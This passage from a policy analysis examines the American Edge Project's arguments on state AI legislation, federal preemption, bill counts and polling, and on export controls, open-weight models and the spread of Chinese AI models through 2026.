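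In the December 2025 report, AEP listed six states as "legal risk hotspots": New York, Massachusetts, Texas, California, Illinois and New Jersey. This is the closest it has come to criticising individual states. The six had introduced the most AI bills, which AEP said created uncertainty for innovators across the country. Colorado, whose law business groups often single out, is not on the list because AEP ranked states by the number of bills, not by what their laws require.

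AEP's own rankings also fit poorly with its claim that states showing "regulatory restraint" attract more AI business. Four of the six hotspots are among the five leading states for AI investment, and Illinois is among the leaders in data-centre construction. Texas is a hotspot and a leader in investment, technology jobs and data centres. Large states generally have more business activity and more bills, so the rankings cannot establish either that bills drive investment away or that regulation is harmless.

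The two groups were also careless with their job figures. In December they projected that data centres, including some that companies had only announced, would create 5.4 million temporary and permanent jobs. In January they described this projection as an AI surge "creating more than five million jobs".

### Whether state laws burden small firms

AEP's advertisements featuring business owners reflect a serious argument that other groups have made in more detail. The App Association (2025), which speaks for small software companies, argues that state laws can hurt firms that use AI but don't develop it. If a law makes a developer delay or withdraw a tool, a shop that depends on it for marketing or security suffers too. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the rising cost of complying with different state laws threatens small businesses and slows AI adoption. Crenshaw would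 let states keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws, which is a narrower request than a general pause.

Another objection to state AI laws does not depend on the cost of compliance. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (January 2026), from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and its coalition, supports federal preemption on the grounds that a few states could end up setting standards for the whole country, with voters elsewhere having no say in them.

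Evidence on the cost is limited. The App Association concedes that the full financial impact "remains unclear". S&P Global reported that measuring the broader effect would take time, though one person it quoted said smaller technology companies were already affected.

The laws on advanced models apply to very few companies. SB 53's main duties cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and RAISE as enacted covers those that have spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The beverage company in "Game Changer" would have no duties under either law. The laws could harm it only through their effects on the developers of the tools it uses, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that leading developers already published some of the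 safety information that such bills required. Colorado's Act applies to many more businesses, but it exempts those with fewer than 50 employees from some of its duties.

*How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), by Engine, a group that represents startups, drew similar distinctions. Engine expected SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty, though much less than SB 1047 would have, and was more worried about RAISE. New York then heavily amended RAISE at the last minute to bring it closer to SB 53.

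The two laws still differ, as this comparison from Davis Wright Tremaine shows.

| | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die imminently |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more deaths, or $1 billion in damage | 50 or more deaths, or $1 billion in damage |

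These differences make more work for lawyers, but a company can still obey both laws. A developer could plan around the lower death threshold and report every incident by the earlier deadline. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) therefore regards RAISE as harmonising with California's law instead of adding to a patchwork. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reviewed state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus* and also found a growing consensus. All this is a good answer to the charge that the laws conflict, though future ones could still diverge.

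Schneier on Security argues that the complaint "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have coped with local rules. But car makers also have federal safety standards, which generally override state standards that differ. The comparison supports national rules for AI at least as well as it supports leaving regulation to the states.

CSIS and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, have objected that preemption without federal standards would weaken trust in AI and slow its adoption. This objection is awkward for AEP, which lists adoption among the areas where China is ahead. A pause of five to ten years would remove state rules immediately without requiring Congress to replace them. AEP's call in January 2026 for federal guardrails partly answers the objection, but only if the guardrails are strong enough for people to trust.

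### How many bills become law

AEP measures the threat from regulation by the number of bills lawmakers introduce. It cites 743 federal and state bills in 2024, and more than 1,100 state bills alone in 2025. Neither figure measures how many rules a business has to follow, because most bills fail.

Three other organisations have published useful counts. ALEC, which published the *State AI Policy Toolkit*, is a group of conservative state legislators and business representatives that shares AEP's preference for light rules. The Transparency Coalition (2025) favours more regulation. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a business-friendly research group, counted bills in Congress.

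| Period | Counted by | Level | Introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Common Sense Institute | Federal | Over 150 | None |
| 2024 | American Edge Project | Federal and state | 743 | Not given |
| 2024 | ALEC | State | Over 600 | Not given |
| 2025 | American Edge Project and TECNA | State | Over 1,100 | Not given |
| 2025 | ALEC | State | Over 1,000 | Fewer than 15% |
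| 2025, to late October | Transparency Coalition | State | Nearly 600 | 73 |

The counts of bills introduced in 2025 differ by almost a factor of two, probably because the organisations define an AI bill differently. The shares that became law are much closer. The Transparency Coalition's 73 laws are about 12% of the bills it tracked, which is consistent with ALEC's "fewer than 15%". At rates of 12% to 15%, between 130 and 165 of AEP's 1,100 bills would have become law. The 73 laws came from 27 states, so by that count 23 states had enacted none.

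AEP could reply that bills impose costs before they pass, since companies have to track them and may delay investments until they know the outcome. Laws also accumulate from year to year, and a single broad one like Colorado's can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. These are reasons to examine what the laws require, but they do not justify measuring the burden by the number of bills.

### What the polls asked

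Polls appear to conflict on whether the public supports AEP's position. In one, 55% of respondents opposed the moratorium on state laws and 18% supported it. In another, 69% called a single national standard for AI important.

Someone who wants firm national rules could favour a single national standard and oppose a moratorium. A moratorium takes state rules away, whereas the phrase "a single national standard" suggests that rules will exist, but does not specify how strict they would be or whether they would override stronger state laws. Kelly's "single playbook" resembles the more popular wording, but his earlier request for a five-to-ten-year pause was much closer to the unpopular one.

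The public also seems to disagree with AEP about speed. Transformer cited a poll from around the time of the 2024 advertisements in which both Republican and Democratic voters preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The word "careful" may have attracted some of them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported a 2026 survey in which Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on competition with China outnumbered those who expected a positive one by 38 percentage points. Some may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more dangerous, not that the United States would lose. Even so, few people seem to share AEP's view of AI as the way to beat China.

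The same survey found that opposition to local data centres had risen sharply. AEP's chief executive responded in a September Fox News article, *To beat China in AI, America must work with communities* (Kelly, 2026), which addressed the spread of data-centre moratoriums to more than 200 communities and promoted an "AI Infrastructure Compact" to protect local resources and electricity customers. A federal pause on state AI laws might not have affected these local moratoriums, and the White House's March framework would leave zoning to the states.

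## Export controls and open-weight models

The US government can restrict exports of AI chips, the weights of closed models and the weights of open-weight models. Chips are physical goods, so officials can require a licence and stop a shipment. The weights of a closed model are a secret file, and the government can require a licence before the developer stores a copy abroad. Foreign customers don't need the file, because they use the model over the internet. The weights of an open-weight model, which AEP calls "open-source", are public. The government could forbid a developer to publish them, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

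In the December 2024 brief, the American Edge Project (AEP) urged lawmakers to avoid "unilateral restrictions" on exporting American AI systems or on access to them, and objected in particular to limits on open-source models. It also warned against "unduly" restricting exports. The words "unilateral" and "unduly" leave room for narrow limits, or for limits adopted jointly with allies, but AEP gave no example of a limit it would accept.

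AEP has no known position on selling chips to China. In its report on AI competition, AEP called on the United States to "urgently invest in advanced chips", as Florida Politics reported, and in the brief it asked for investment in semiconductor production. Both requests concern making chips, not exporting them. AEP's race argument doesn't imply a position either, since someone who accepts it could want to deny China chips or to keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones.

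The Lexington Institute's *Race For The Future*, a study from 2025 or later, does recommend "limited, but highly targeted" controls, especially on advanced chips. Its next sentence, on AI models, is identical to one in AEP's brief, including the phrase "public section innovation", presumably a slip for "public sector". The Lexington Institute received money from AEP in 2020, and the study cites an AEP survey. But the study does not say that AEP paid for it or helped to write it, so its view on chips cannot be treated as AEP's.

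### The case for exporting American models

AEP gave three main reasons for its position. It said Chinese companies were already offering free and cheap models to poorer countries, which would have no American alternative if Washington withheld its own. It also argued that China had already gained access to American models, so restrictions would keep little from it, and that wide use of American systems would spread American standards. AEP added that restrictions would harm innovation at American universities.

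According to Just Security, CNAS, CSET and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a similar argument during the debate over the White House's AI Action Plan. They warned that without good American alternatives, China could embed "authoritarian values" in the models that developing countries adopt. The finished plan endorsed open models partly for their "geostrategic" value, FedScoop (2025) reported. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also argues for open models on economic grounds, saying they make it harder for a handful of companies to decide who gets AI and at what price.

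The argument depends on American companies having open models that foreign customers want. If they don't, lifting every restriction would change little.

### Whether open weights help China

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, argued that China's reliance on open-source models gives it a way around export controls. Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, which the United States tries to keep from Chinese companies. When an American model is open for anyone to download, a Chinese laboratory can adapt it using far less computing power than it would need to train its own.

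AEP addresses this objection in one sentence of its brief, stating that China has accessed, and "possibly stolen", America's most sophisticated models and that Chinese models now exceed them. As evidence of access, AEP linked to a report that OpenAI's models were still available in China through Microsoft's Azure cloud. But Azure customers can only send questions to a model. They never receive its weights, and Microsoft can close their accounts. For the possible theft, AEP linked to a story about a hack at OpenAI, but theft is a reason to guard weights more closely, not to publish them.

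The remark about Chinese models is a better answer, though AEP did not develop it. A free American model gives a laboratory in Beijing little if the laboratory can download a stronger Chinese one. The claim that China's best models are stronger than America's was doubtful in 2024 and wrong in 2026 if it includes closed models. For open-weight models alone, it had become plausible by July 2026, when CAISI judged that China's GLM-5.2 was probably the best at its release. Publishing the weights of a leading closed American model, by contrast, would give away a lead of several months, a distinction AEP's brief does not make.

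American companies have since defended open weights on other grounds. More than 200 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI but not AEP, signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. These arguments apply to criminals and accidents, but the letter never mentions China or addresses what a rival government could do with the weights.

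### Meta's interest

Meta stood to gain from AEP's position because in 2024 it was giving away its Llama models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best ones closed. A limit on open weights would have hurt Meta more than these main American rivals. But AEP's donors for that year are unknown, and AEP opposed limits on closed models too. Meta's interest is a reason to scrutinize the recommendation, but it doesn't show that Meta asked for it.

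Meta's commitment to open weights later became less certain. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta signed the 2026 letter, but so did OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed, so its signature is not evidence that it still releases its best models openly.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a month after AEP's brief, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the largest closed models, but exempted open-weight models. It also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies kept essentially unrestricted access to American chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a near-ban.

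| | AEP's position | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Invest in them; no known position on exports | Licences, with limits that varied by country |
| Weights of closed models | Avoid undue or unilateral restrictions | Licences for the largest models |
| Open-weight models | Avoid restrictions on these especially | Exempt |

The rule therefore did not restrict the models that AEP was most concerned about. Its treatment of closed models did conflict with the brief, but foreign customers could still use those models over the internet, so most of the burden fell on chip sales.

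Other critics attacked that part of the rule. Chip and AI executives said it would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips they needed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Brookings argued against the rule, with a focus on chips, in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. Google objected to "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, Just Security reported.

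AEP's reasoning about models could extend to chips, because a country that can't buy enough from America has a reason to turn to China. But China has far fewer chips to offer than models. Feith (2026), who argued for chip controls in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, at least 43 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. A buyer who couldn't get American technology might find a Chinese model within minutes, but would struggle to find enough Chinese chips to fill a data centre.

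Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the licensing requirements, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, another law firm's analysis, reported that the administration wanted to share AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. CNAS (2025) described the change as a shift from restricting American technology to promoting it abroad, including through large deals with Gulf states. This brought federal policy closer to AEP's brief, though nothing on record shows that AEP influenced the change.

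In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that America should export advanced computing power, but not to China. AEP could adopt this view without contradicting its brief.

### The spread of Chinese models

AEP was right that Chinese open-weight models would spread quickly. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for 'open' AI models* reports on a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, which found that new Chinese models accounted for 17% of open-model downloads over a year and American ones for 15.8%. It was the first time China had led. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed 700 million downloads and that developers have built more than 180,000 other models from them.

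Chinese open models have also spread in the countries AEP was worried about. The Asia Society says they are becoming the usual basis for national AI projects among China's Belt and Road partners. The computer scientist Andrew Ng says in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that countries across Africa use DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models far more than American ones. Download counts are only a rough measure of use, because one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy, but they are consistent with Ng's account.

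Export restrictions cannot explain this growth, because the Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models. Ng says that American companies lead in closed models and China leads in open ones, so countries that want an open model choose a Chinese one. Price also matters. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) credits Chinese models with 90% of the capabilities of an American model at a lower price. These explanations support AEP's call for America to lead in open models, but they suggest that avoiding export limits is not enough.

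American companies have also chosen Chinese models. AEP's brief gave the early example of Abacus AI, a San Francisco startup that had adapted Qwen and named the result "Liberated Qwen". By November 2026, much larger firms were doing so too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, covered a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. DoorDash had also signed the July letter on American leadership in open weights.

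The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The warning supports AEP's claim that cheap technology can create dependence. But this dependence differs from the kind AEP feared after Huawei's success in 5G. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using and retraining it whatever the Chinese developer does, though it may still need China for the next version.

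AEP also predicted that Chinese models would spread Communist Party values and authoritarian standards. Adoption figures don't show whether this is happening, because a bank that uses a censored model to sort invoices, for example, may never ask it about Tiananmen Square. Evidence for the prediction would be a change in users' beliefs or governments' AI rules after they choose Chinese models.

### Whether China will keep releasing its best models

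AEP's brief describes open-source systems as "the cornerstone" of China's AI strategy, but Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If Chinese companies withhold them, American developers could regain users by releasing good open models. Customers who already depend on Chinese models might instead pay for the closed successors, which would fit AEP's warning better. As of December 2026, the closure was only a forecast, and Chinese companies still released the best open-weight models.

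### The 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Chip controls may do more than any rule on models to slow the Chinese releases that worry AEP. Feith testified that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also cites a shortage of capital, and explains that many Chinese developers save computing power with a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the model on each piece of text.

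The controls have had gaps. Chinese laboratories could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any. Some restricted chips may also have reached China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* cites reports that developers trained the Chinese model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at least partly in China.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the first gap. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's November 2026 note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power (*US chip curbs,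 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

Even strict chip controls would leave China with the models it has already released. In *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Ngor Luong argues that open models let Chinese factories use AI with less computing power. The factories then produce data that can improve later systems, and controls on advanced chips do little to stop this. Luong's argument supports AEP's case on adoption. It also implies that the new rule could delay Moonshot's next model while use of its existing models kept growing.
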